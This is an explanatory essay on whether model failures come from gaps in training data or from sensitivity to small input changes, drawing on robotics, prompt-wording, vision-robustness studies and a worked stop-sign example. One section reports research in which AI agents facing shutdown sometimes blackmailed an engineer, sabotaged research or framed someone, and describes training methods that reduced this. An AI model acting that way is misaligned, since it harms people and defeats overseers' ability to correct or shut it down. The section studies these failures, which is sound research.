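Filling in missing combinations takes a lot of work in robotics, because somebody has to demonstrate each task. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* tested how many of the combinations a simulated robot arm needs demonstrated. The robot had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

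The researchers chose 16 of the tasks so that every pair of object and container, object and button, and container and button occurred exactly once. One way to do this is to number the options from 0 to 3, take all 16 pairs of object and container, and give each pair the button whose number is the remainder when their sum is divided by 4. Object 2 and container 3 then go with button 1. Robots trained on the 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Robots trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, the smaller set gave better results because each task received more of them.

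Covering each single value was far from enough. Here are the results for three robots, each trained on a different number of tasks:

| Tasks in training | Loss on new demonstrations, trained tasks | Loss on new demonstrations, other tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on trained tasks hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at that column would have no reason to prefer 16 tasks to four.

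The smallest training set paired object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. Any one of the three instructions was enough to identify the task, much as the background identified the object in the earlier two-feature example. The robot succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at the other 60 tasks. After further training with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded in 54.7%. By then it had seen the 60 tasks, but a robot trained from scratch on as many demonstrations did much worse. The first robot had evidently learnt to grasp, place and press, but not to link a new instruction to the right movements.

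Pairs are enough here because the choice of button has no effect on how to grasp the object. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but its instructions named only the second container, so the right place for the first object depended on an instruction about the second. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container in those tasks from 12 to 9, 6 and 4. With fewer pairs, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and put both objects in the same container more often. With only four, it also became worse at grasping.

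Splitting the work into stages did not solve this problem. A robot that received only the instruction for its current stage did well on the three-part task, even with sparse training data. But it could not reliably choose a different container for the first object, because it had not yet received the instruction that named the second object.

The strong results come from simulated demonstrations by a planning program. In a test with human demonstrations and 27 possible tasks, the robot succeeded in 11.7% of attempts at the nine trained tasks and 13.0% at the other 18. The two rates are similar, but success on the trained tasks was too low for the comparison to show much about generalisation. The researchers also trained their robots' control networks from scratch, apart from a ready-made image encoder. It is still unclear whether pairs would be enough for the large pretrained models that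 now control many robots.

### Rewording the prompt

For a language model, the natural equivalent of sensor noise is a change in the prompt that leaves the right answer the same. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied details of format, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites this result and several later ones. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the instructions changed which model scored highest. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst of several equivalent prompts and 54.9% with the best.

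Instruction tuning trains a model on examples of people's requests and good responses. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that this raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity to wording in place, and that tuned models still do worse when a valid instruction is worded in a way that did not appear in the tuning data.

More recent measurements still show large effects from small changes to prompts. Prompts often include a few solved examples before the real question. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates these examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. Reordering the examples can also change accuracy substantially, and the best order for one model is often poor for another. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites work in which an extra space or a polite phrase altered a model's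 answers. It also cites tests of open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, in which even strong models did much worse on their worst prompts, which were hard to predict.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) separates kinds of rewording, such as changes of vocabulary, grammar and word form. It covers five chat models, 120 tasks and 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. A suitable kind of rewording could raise a model's score above what it achieved with the original prompt. A test that uses only one prompt therefore partly measures how well that prompt suits the model. Models that also take images have been studied less, although *Promptception* (2025) cites evidence that they are also sensitive to wording.

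The gap between the best and worst prompts is easy to misread because it grows with the number of prompts tested. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly whatever the format, and a team tests ten formats, each on a different set of 100 questions. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 14 points. Most researchers use the same questions for every format, which makes the accidental gap smaller. Chance could still account for much of a ten-point gap, but it cannot explain a gap of 76 points.

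*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It treats a language model as a function h and uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates how the output changes when the input changes slightly:

h(x′) − h(x) ≈ ∇h(x) · (x′ − x).

Here x and x′ are lists of numbers that represent two wordings, and ∇h(x) measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number in x. Two wordings that mean the same thing to a person can have different lists. If many small differences between the lists push the output in the same direction, their effects add up, as the effects of changing 10,000 pixels did in the earlier example.

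Part of the measured effect comes from scoring. If the expected answer is "Paris" and a reworded prompt leads the model to write "It's the French capital", an exact-match program will mark a correct answer wrong. Other programs compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, and the most probable option can differ from the one the model would have written. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models became more stable. They conclude that current models are more robust to rewording than earlier studies had suggested.

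This objection is strong for benchmark scores but weaker for models in use. If a hospital's software reads only "yes" or "no" from a model's output, it will fail when a reworded prompt makes the model answer in a paragraph, even a correct one. The objection also cannot explain cases where the model's conclusion changes. Many of the largest reported gaps come from older or smaller open models, so they are poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

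### Moving the camera

Robot tasks provide a clearer test because success does not depend on how someone marks a written answer. Many researchers use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, to evaluate vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best models complete well over 90% of the standard tasks, but the scene layouts in those tasks closely match the demonstrations used to train the models.

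In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven things: the arrangement of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Moderate changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position lowered success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changing the wording had little effect, but further tests showed that the models largely ignored the instructions, so this result is not evidence of robustness.

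*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger drop, from over 90% to 0%, when the test changed the objects, their positions, the instructions or the surroundings in reasonable ways. Some models made the usual grasping movement even when the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object or gave a nonsense instruction. Like the digit classifiers that kept the old label after an image had become a different digit, the models were insensitive to changes that should have altered their response. They were also highly sensitive to a shift of the camera, which should have made no difference.

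Both tests used models from 2025. They measure sensitivity by paired comparison, but a standard LIBERO model has also seen very few camera positions in training, so more varied demonstrations might remove much of the drop.

### Can good behaviour have a coverage gap?

Developers also train language models to behave well, for instance to refuse harmful requests and not deceive people. This training has gaps, like any other, because developers cannot include every situation in which a model might misbehave.

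Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found one of these weaknesses in 2025. Researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas as agents with access to tools such as email. In one scenario, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in situations that this training didn't cover, the model falls back on patterns from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

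The obvious way to fill the gap was to train the model on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it took the unethical option in three test scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Fine-tuning examples | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
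| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well and discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Training on ten thousand examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the test made surprisingly little difference. Adding an explanation of why the AI acted as it did helped far more. In the examples used for the last two rows, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, which is quite unlike the test. Yet this set matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

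Training on advice also generalised better to other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of that audit among the models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

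A coverage gap explains only part of these results. The second and third rows of the table cover the same kind of situation but differ in the quality of the responses. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and left the people's questions unchanged. This improved the labels but not the coverage of the inputs, and it reduced the rate from 19% to about 1%.

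In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the inputs in training conversations about harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Scores on the dilemmas then improved somewhat faster during training. The lack of tools in the original data was therefore part of the problem, but the modest effect suggests that it was not the whole problem.

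Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later training. Claude Opus 4.5 and later models benefited from these methods, and Opus 4.5 took no unethical action in the test scenarios. The researchers stress that this result on their current tests does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

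Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they trained models on documents about a specification of the intended behaviour before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The fine-tuning examples fitted both sets of values equally well, so the documents determined which set a model learned, just as the starting weights determined the outcome in the two-feature example.

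OpenAI had less success training models on documents about AI behaviour. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which it published in March 2026, compares three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, the second on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training, with no separate safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first version did best and the second did worst. In realistic conversations, the first two did about equally well on most tests. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores.

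The two companies' results do not directly conflict. OpenAI used fictional cases from an earlier study of the same approach by Tice and colleagues, whereas many of Anthropic's documents discussed its constitution, and Anthropic also used high-quality chat examples. On the one test that both companies ran, a blackmail scenario, OpenAI's model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. But the comparison shows that training on documents about good behaviour does not reliably produce that behaviour in new situations.

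Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is from December, seven months after the results of Kutasov and colleagues.

Fixes for specific, measurable faults seem to carry over better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the study does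 not show how well such methods would work on a fault that nobody can yet measure.

Removing bad examples from fine-tuning data can also fail to remove an unwanted habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that a model picks up from fine-tuning on another model's responses, such as confusion about the date or a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with those of a different model removed the habit, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not. The remaining responses from the original model were apparently enough to pass the habit on, even though a filter had not flagged them.

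## Are the two causes really separate?

Suppose a detector developed only on data from clear days misses a stop sign in fog. If it finds the sign in the same scene without fog, Hawkins and colleagues would call the miss a noise failure. But the development data contains no fog, so the miss also results from a coverage gap.

The worked example in AMLAS has the same ambiguity. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to keep its precision of 0.90 at every level of six features, including rain and fog, and call this a robustness requirement. They also require the data to include every viable combination of those features, and call this completeness. The team in the example finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. If the team makes these by drawing rain onto clear images, it is filling a coverage gap with perturbations.

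There may be only one cause, because a corruption absent from the development data may simply be another missing feature. If so, models should perform well on corruptions included in that data and badly on all others.

### Robustness or exposure?

ImageNet-C, a collection of blurred, noisy and compressed photographs, was a fair test of unfamiliar corruptions when most models were trained on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many models now learn from pictures from across the web, where blur and compression are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions during training rather than robustness. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found examples resembling all four families of corruption in ImageNet-C.

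They then designed six distortions that should be very rare on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of a picture with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short vertical strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
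- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five strengths. Applying them to 4,368 photographs produces more than 130,000 images. The images fall into 16 classes, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and made 11,400 choices in all.

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they fine-tuned one large model, ViT-H, on 336,000 other images with the same distortions. The table gives ViT-H's accuracy before and after fine-tuning, along with the scores of the best model overall (EVA-G) and the best person.

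| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | EVA-G | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 48.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 70.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on every distortion and hardly changed accuracy on clean images, which went from 99.8% to 99.2%. At the strongest level of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. In a paired test before fine-tuning, these errors would have counted as sensitivity, but training on examples of the distortions removed most of them, which is the best evidence that the two causes are the same.

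The results on LAION-C do not prove that models score highly on ImageNet-C because they saw similar distortions in training. Li and colleagues treat the difficulty of their images as one sign that the distortions are unfamiliar, but they chose distortions that had challenged models in early tests. Some of the images would be hard even if the distortions were familiar. In the sticker distortion, for example, stickers cover about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. A separate measure avoids this problem by comparing the internal features that a network computes for two collections of images. By this measure, LAION-C is at a distance of about 70 from the web pictures, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

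A more direct test is to remove a condition from the web data and train a new model. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, did this for artistic style. CLIP recognises objects in drawings and paintings well, but it did noticeably worse when they trained it only on 57 million natural photographs. At least 7.9% of the web pictures in a collection of 200 million were drawings, paintings or similar, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. Many researchers had nevertheless taken CLIP's success on such pictures as evidence that it generalises from photographs. CLIP still did well in an earlier study that removed only the pictures most similar to the test images, but at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were drawings, paintings or similar.

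### Doing well on the unfamiliar

Some models did well on LAION-C before fine-tuning, so a new corruption isn't always just a missing feature. EVA-G averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. It was slightly behind the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, and far ahead on the other three distortions. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, averaged 54.1% and 50.2%. A ResNet50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. The larger models had probably never seen these distortions, so their training must have given them some robustness beyond the corruptions in their data.

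Part of this may still be less obvious exposure. EVA models learn partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and a picture with hidden patches is rather like one covered in stickers. BEiT v2, which learns similarly, also did fairly well on stickers (43.8%) but scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so practice with hidden patches evidently doesn't help with every kind of obstruction. Li and colleagues also suspect that models use bits of background that remain visible between the stickers, in which case a high score would be partly due to a shortcut.

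### Does one kind of noise prepare a model for another?

Training a network on one kind of noise can leave it sensitive to another, which suggests that sensitivity is not a single property of a model. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, using networks that sort photographs into 16 classes. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person. A network trained on either kind did well on that kind but was close to guessing on the other. The network trained on uniform noise beat people at classifying images with that noise, but there were no human results for salt-and-pepper noise.

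Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks robust to a kind they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on every distortion in their experiment except one of the two kinds of noise. These networks scored 11% to 14% on the missing kind, while a network trained specifically on it scored over 70%.

People often cite this result to show that covering more conditions does not make a model robust. That is a reason to treat the two causes as separate, because a team could fill every listed gap and still have a sensitive model. But the result also fits the view that they are not separate. If each kind of noise is a different feature, a network trained on one kind has a coverage gap for the other, so we should expect it to fail there.

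Later work partly overturned the result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy on the non-noise corruptions in ImageNet-C (blur, weather and digital) rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. The network scored about 76% on clean images, so noise training closed only about a seventh of the gap between its accuracy on clean and corrupted images. The strength of the training noise mattered a lot, and Rusak and colleagues note that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise.

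### Similarity predicts transfer

A possible explanation for the mixed results is that training on one corruption helps with others that look like it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, worked out a way to measure this. They apply a change t, such as a blur or a shift, to a set of images and record the average change f(t) in a network's internal features. The distance between a training scheme and a test corruption is then

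d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where a runs over the changes that the training scheme produces and f̄(c) is the average for the corruption. The distance is small if at least one change in training comes close to the corruption, even if most do not.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions they tested, networks whose training images were closer to the corrupted images clearly tended to make fewer errors on them. For instance, training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image helped with motion blur, although no training image had it.

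They then built 30 new corruptions, picked the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary network found them about as hard. These are the error rates for five kinds of training:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
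| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of each image, cut the error rate by 8.8 points on the familiar benchmark but by only 1.1 on the new one. Most of its apparent robustness came from covering conditions similar to those in the familiar benchmark. The last scheme in the table, which combines many different changes, kept more than half of its advantage on the new benchmark. It may have made the network more robust in general, or a wide mix of changes may just be more likely to include something close to any new corruption. The measurements don't show which explanation is right, and the difference may not matter to a developer.

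### Artificial corruptions and real photographs

Robustness to artificial corruptions would be a useful stand-in for coverage if it predicted how well a model handles new real photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using 204 ImageNet models. One of their test sets was ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by almost the same procedure as the original test set.

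Better models do better on both sets, so Taori and colleagues first remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fit a curve β to the results of standard models and define a model's effective robustness as

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted set) − β(accuracy on the original set).

Suppose standard models that score 76% on the original photographs usually score 64% on the new ones. A model that scores 76% on the originals and 66% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

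Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had only a 0.24 correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For robustness to adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05, or practically none. Only larger and more varied training data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and only slightly. At best, it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and one model trained on 300 million images had no advantage.

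A different test in the same study gave nearly the opposite result. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and looked for the model's worst answer among neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. A model can get one frame right and its neighbour wrong, so these errors occur very close to images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better on one video collection, and 4.9 on another, than their accuracy on single frames would predict. Training against tiny pixel changes made models more consistent from frame to frame but did little for new photographs. I find this the most convincing evidence for two causes, because if there were only one, the same training should have had similar effects on both kinds of error.

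The adversarially trained models were still not the best choice for video. They were less accurate to begin with, and the ResNet50 versions did worse on the neighbouring frames than ordinary ResNet50 models, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection. One very large model trained on extra data did well on both the video frames and the new photographs, so the two kinds of robustness can also improve together.

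The link between artificial and natural shifts is not always weak either. DeepAugment with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the artificial change resembles the real one. Newer evidence is limited and mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a ResNet50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet and synthetic shifted images improved its accuracy on shifted real photographs, with no significant loss on ImageNet. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), networks trained in three different ways ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts, but two of the three kinds of network had only one training run each.

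### Changes that could occur naturally and changes that could not

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) separates two kinds of adversarial perturbation differently, by whether the perturbed image could have come from the same source as the data. Slanting a handwritten 7 gives another plausible 7, but adding faint grey speckle to its black background gives an image that would not appear in the data.

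One experiment used a program to draw the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly moved, slanted, resized and turned, so that the data's natural variation was known exactly. It then tested classifiers against two attacks. The first could change only a letter's position, slant, size and rotation, so it always produced a letter that the program might have drawn. The second could change any pixel by a limited amount. It nearly always produced an image outside the natural variation, and the closest letter that the program could have drawn was almost always the original.

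Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more images, the classifiers made fewer ordinary errors, and attacks that stayed within the natural variation of the images succeeded less often. The success rate of attacks that went outside it hardly changed. Errors within the natural variation therefore behave like ordinary failures to generalise, while errors outside it do not. The results were similar for handwritten characters. For pictures of clothing, where they could only approximate the natural variation, the link between ordinary errors and the success of attacks within that variation was weaker.

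More data did reduce the success of the second attack on adversarially trained networks, consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that such training needs many more examples. But according to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), adversarial training concentrates on changes that move inputs outside the data's natural variation and ignores changes within it.

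This line also depends on the data. Speckle is outside the natural variation of clean scanned digits but well within that of frames from a car's camera, because the sensor produces it all the time. Fog is outside the variation of images collected on clear days, even though the car is meant to operate in it.

### How the line moves with the grid

In Xu and Mannor's two-term bound, a failure counts as sensitivity if its cell contains development examples and as missing coverage if its cell is empty. Redrawing the cells can therefore change how the same failure is classified.

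Suppose a detector works at fog levels up to 0.5 and fails at all higher levels. Its development data covers levels from 0 to 0.4, and in use all levels from 0 to 1 are equally common. If we divide the fog scale into equal cells, the failures split up like this:

| Number of cells | Failures in cells with development data | Failures in empty cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
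| 10 | 0% | 100% |

With one cell, the development data counts as covering fog, so every failure looks like sensitivity. With three cells, the middle one runs from 0.33 to 0.67 and contains some development images as well as the third of the failures that lie between 0.5 and 0.67. With ten cells, every failure falls in a cell with no development images. The detector, the images and the errors are the same in all three rows.

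To be useful in practice, a grid needs more than one cell but fewer than one for every possible image. Mintun's results suggest that two conditions could share a cell if they are similar enough for training on one to help with the other. By that standard, shifted copies and motion blur might share a cell, while salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise would need separate ones, at least at the strengths that Geirhos and colleagues used.

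However, developers should not define cells by where a particular model succeeds. If a cell ended wherever the model began to fail, no failure could occur inside a covered cell, and sensitivity would be ruled out as a cause by definition. Developers need to fix the cells beforehand, using conditions that people can recognise or a separate measure of similarity, and report the grid with any claim about the cause of a failure.

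### When the distinction helps with a repair

When a program can imitate a known corruption, both diagnoses often lead to the same repair. Whether a team blames missing coverage or sensitivity for errors on blurred signs, it will train the detector on blurred images. This takes little work, because blurred copies of existing images keep their labels and few copies may be enough. In one of Mintun's experiments, the error on one type of noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

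Gaps in what the pictures show are harder to fill. Adding blur or speckle won't help a detector recognise a type of sign that is missing from its training pictures, so somebody has to find, photograph and label examples. The weak correlations in Taori's study suggest that spending the budget on artificial noise may do little to improve the detector's performance in new places.

The distinction matters most when someone may attack the system. Collecting more ordinary images did not protect Stutz's classifiers against changes to individual pixels. Adversarial training does protect against such changes, but it can make models worse at handling ordinary corruptions. Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 32.0% on corruptions other than noise, compared with 42.3% for a normally trained one. If a detector fails in fog because its training data lacks fog images,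 a team that mistakes the problem for general sensitivity and uses adversarial training could make it worse in fog.

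## How do you tell which cause produced a failure?

A team that gets the cause wrong may spend months collecting pictures it does not need, or choose a repair that makes its detector worse. Hawkins and colleagues warn that, unlike in ordinary software testing, it is hard to see how to change a learnt model to fix a problem found in testing. They do not give a procedure for finding the cause, but the evidence on the two causes suggests five checks, which a team can run roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest.

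The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the checks work. Suppose the stop-sign detector fails on 3% of all test images but on 24% of those that show fog at dusk. The team recorded 1,000 test images of fog at dusk after test drivers complained about missed signs, so it has 240 failures to examine.

### Check the label and the pipeline

A model may appear to fail when its answer is right but the label is wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues that used two sets of labels for retinal images. The same three specialists produced both sets, one by majority vote and the other by settling their disagreements (adjudication). The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels, so an error rate of 10% would have fallen to 7%.

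The team should look at the picture as well as the label. People who label whole videos know from later frames that a sign is there, so they may draw a box around it in a frame where it isn't visible. If people who see only that frame can't find the sign either, neither more data nor a more robust model will help.

The code that prepares images for the model can also cause failures. Cameras usually record pixel values from 0 to 255, and developers often rescale them to the range 0 to 1. If the car's software left out that step, the detector would fail everywhere and the team would soon notice. A camera setting that switches on only in poor light is harder to spot, because it causes failures only at dusk. To look for such differences, the team can run the same stored frames through the development software and the car's software and compare the results. ISO/IEC (2025) call for a similar comparison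 in a draft international standard on the robustness of neural networks, and note that fitting a network to particular hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its robustness.

Checking the labels of only the failures makes a model look better than it is. Suppose reviewers find wrong labels on 12 of the 240 failures, which seems to lower the error rate from 24% to 22.8%. The detector may also have repeated the labellers' mistakes on 12 of the 760 apparent successes, in which case the true rate is still 24%. Reviewers should also check a random sample of successes, without knowing which images were counted as failures and which as successes.

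### Count similar cases

If the labels and the software are sound, the team counts similar images in the development data. Only 40 of the 100,000 images show fog at dusk. If fog at dusk accounts for 0.5% of driving, a proportional sample would contain 500 such images. The 40 images may also come from just two or three drives, so the detector may have seen very few different signs in these conditions.

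Even 500 images might be too few. Hawkins and colleagues note that difficult conditions rarely coincide, so data that represents normal driving will contain few examples of them together. Their example is a car with its high beams on in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side.

A low count makes a coverage gap plausible but does not prove that the gap caused the failures. The team can test this by checking other conditions that are just as rare. If there are also only 40 images of snow at dawn, but the detector fails on just 4% of test images there, scarcity alone cannot explain the 24% failure rate in fog at dusk. Signs may be harder to see in those conditions.

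A high count can also mislead. Thousands of images tagged "fog" might show only thin morning mist, or the labellers might have left the faintest fog untagged. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the MLEAP Consortium's report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identify more than fifteen factors that affect whether data is complete and representative. No method they tested could isolate even a few of them.

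### Take the disturbance away

Next, the team tests whether the detector finds the same signs without the fog. ISO/IEC use the term "minimal pair" for two inputs that differ only in the condition of interest. To get such pairs, the team could film the same signs on foggy and clear evenings with a fixed camera beside the road.

Suppose the team films 50 signs this way. The detector misses 12 of them in fog but finds 11 of those 12 on clear evenings. Fog must have contributed to those 11 failures. If the detector had also missed most of the 12 on clear evenings, the team would look for something unusual about the signs, such as an unfamiliar design.

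These 11 misses are noise failures under the AMLAS definition, but a detector trained on very few examples of fog at dusk would give the same result. This check therefore identifies what triggered the misses, but not whether sensitivity to small input changes or a gap in the training data caused them.

Comparing error rates across larger groups of images can show whether fog is a problem on its own. Suppose the detector fails on 5% of foggy daylight images and 4% of clear images taken at dusk, compared with the usual 3%. Fog adds two points and dusk adds one, so if the effects simply added up, the error rate in fog at dusk would be about 6%. The actual rate of 24% suggests that the combination is the problem, which is typical when the training data lacks images of fog at dusk.

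Removing fog from a picture with software is a poor substitute for using a real pair of foggy and clear pictures. The software also sharpens edges and raises contrast, and the detector may succeed on the cleaned picture only because of those changes. If you instead add artificial fog to a clear picture, the detector may fail because of a flaw in the simulation that is absent from real fog.

### Change the failing image slightly

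The team now makes 20 copies of each failing image, gives each copy a small random change in brightness, position or sensor noise, and runs the detector on them. The detector misreads every copy for 168 of the 240 images (70%) and reads most of the copies correctly for the other 72.

A detector that gets an image and all its close variants wrong has probably learnt the wrong rule for that kind of image, which suggests a coverage gap. If it gets most of the variants right, it has learnt roughly the right rule, and the failure looks more like sensitivity to small changes.

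Random changes are a weak test, however, because their effects mostly cancel. If the earlier 10,000-pixel model scores an image 0.1 on the wrong side of the boundary, practically every copy with random changes of 0.02 per pixel will still be wrong. Yet a change of just over 0.001 per pixel, about a quarter of one brightness level, would correct the answer if every pixel changed in the helpful direction. The 168 persistent failures may therefore include some caused by sensitivity. Searching for the smallest correction would not distinguish the two causes, because small chosen changes can also alter an ordinary network's answer on images from well-covered conditions.

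The cause of the 72 unstable failures is also ambiguous. Suppose the detector reports a sign when its score is above 0.5. A shortage of foggy images might lower its typical score for a foggy sign from 0.9 to 0.55. Many scores would then be so close to the threshold that a little noise could move them across it. These failures would look like sensitivity to small input changes, even though more foggy images would fix them.

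The strength of the changes also matters. If they are too weak, they alter no answers and every failure looks persistent. If they are too strong, they can hide the sign, so the detector misses it in every copy. The team should run the same test on the 760 images that the detector got right and choose a strength that leaves most of those answers unchanged.

### Retrain with a targeted repair

The most informative check is usually also the most expensive. The team changes one thing in the development data, retrains the detector and measures the error rate again. These are the results for fog at dusk:

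| Added to the development data | Error rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | – |
| 2,000 noise-altered copies of existing images | 19% | 5 points |
| 2,000 real images of fog at dusk | 8% | 16 points |
| Both | 5% | 19 points |

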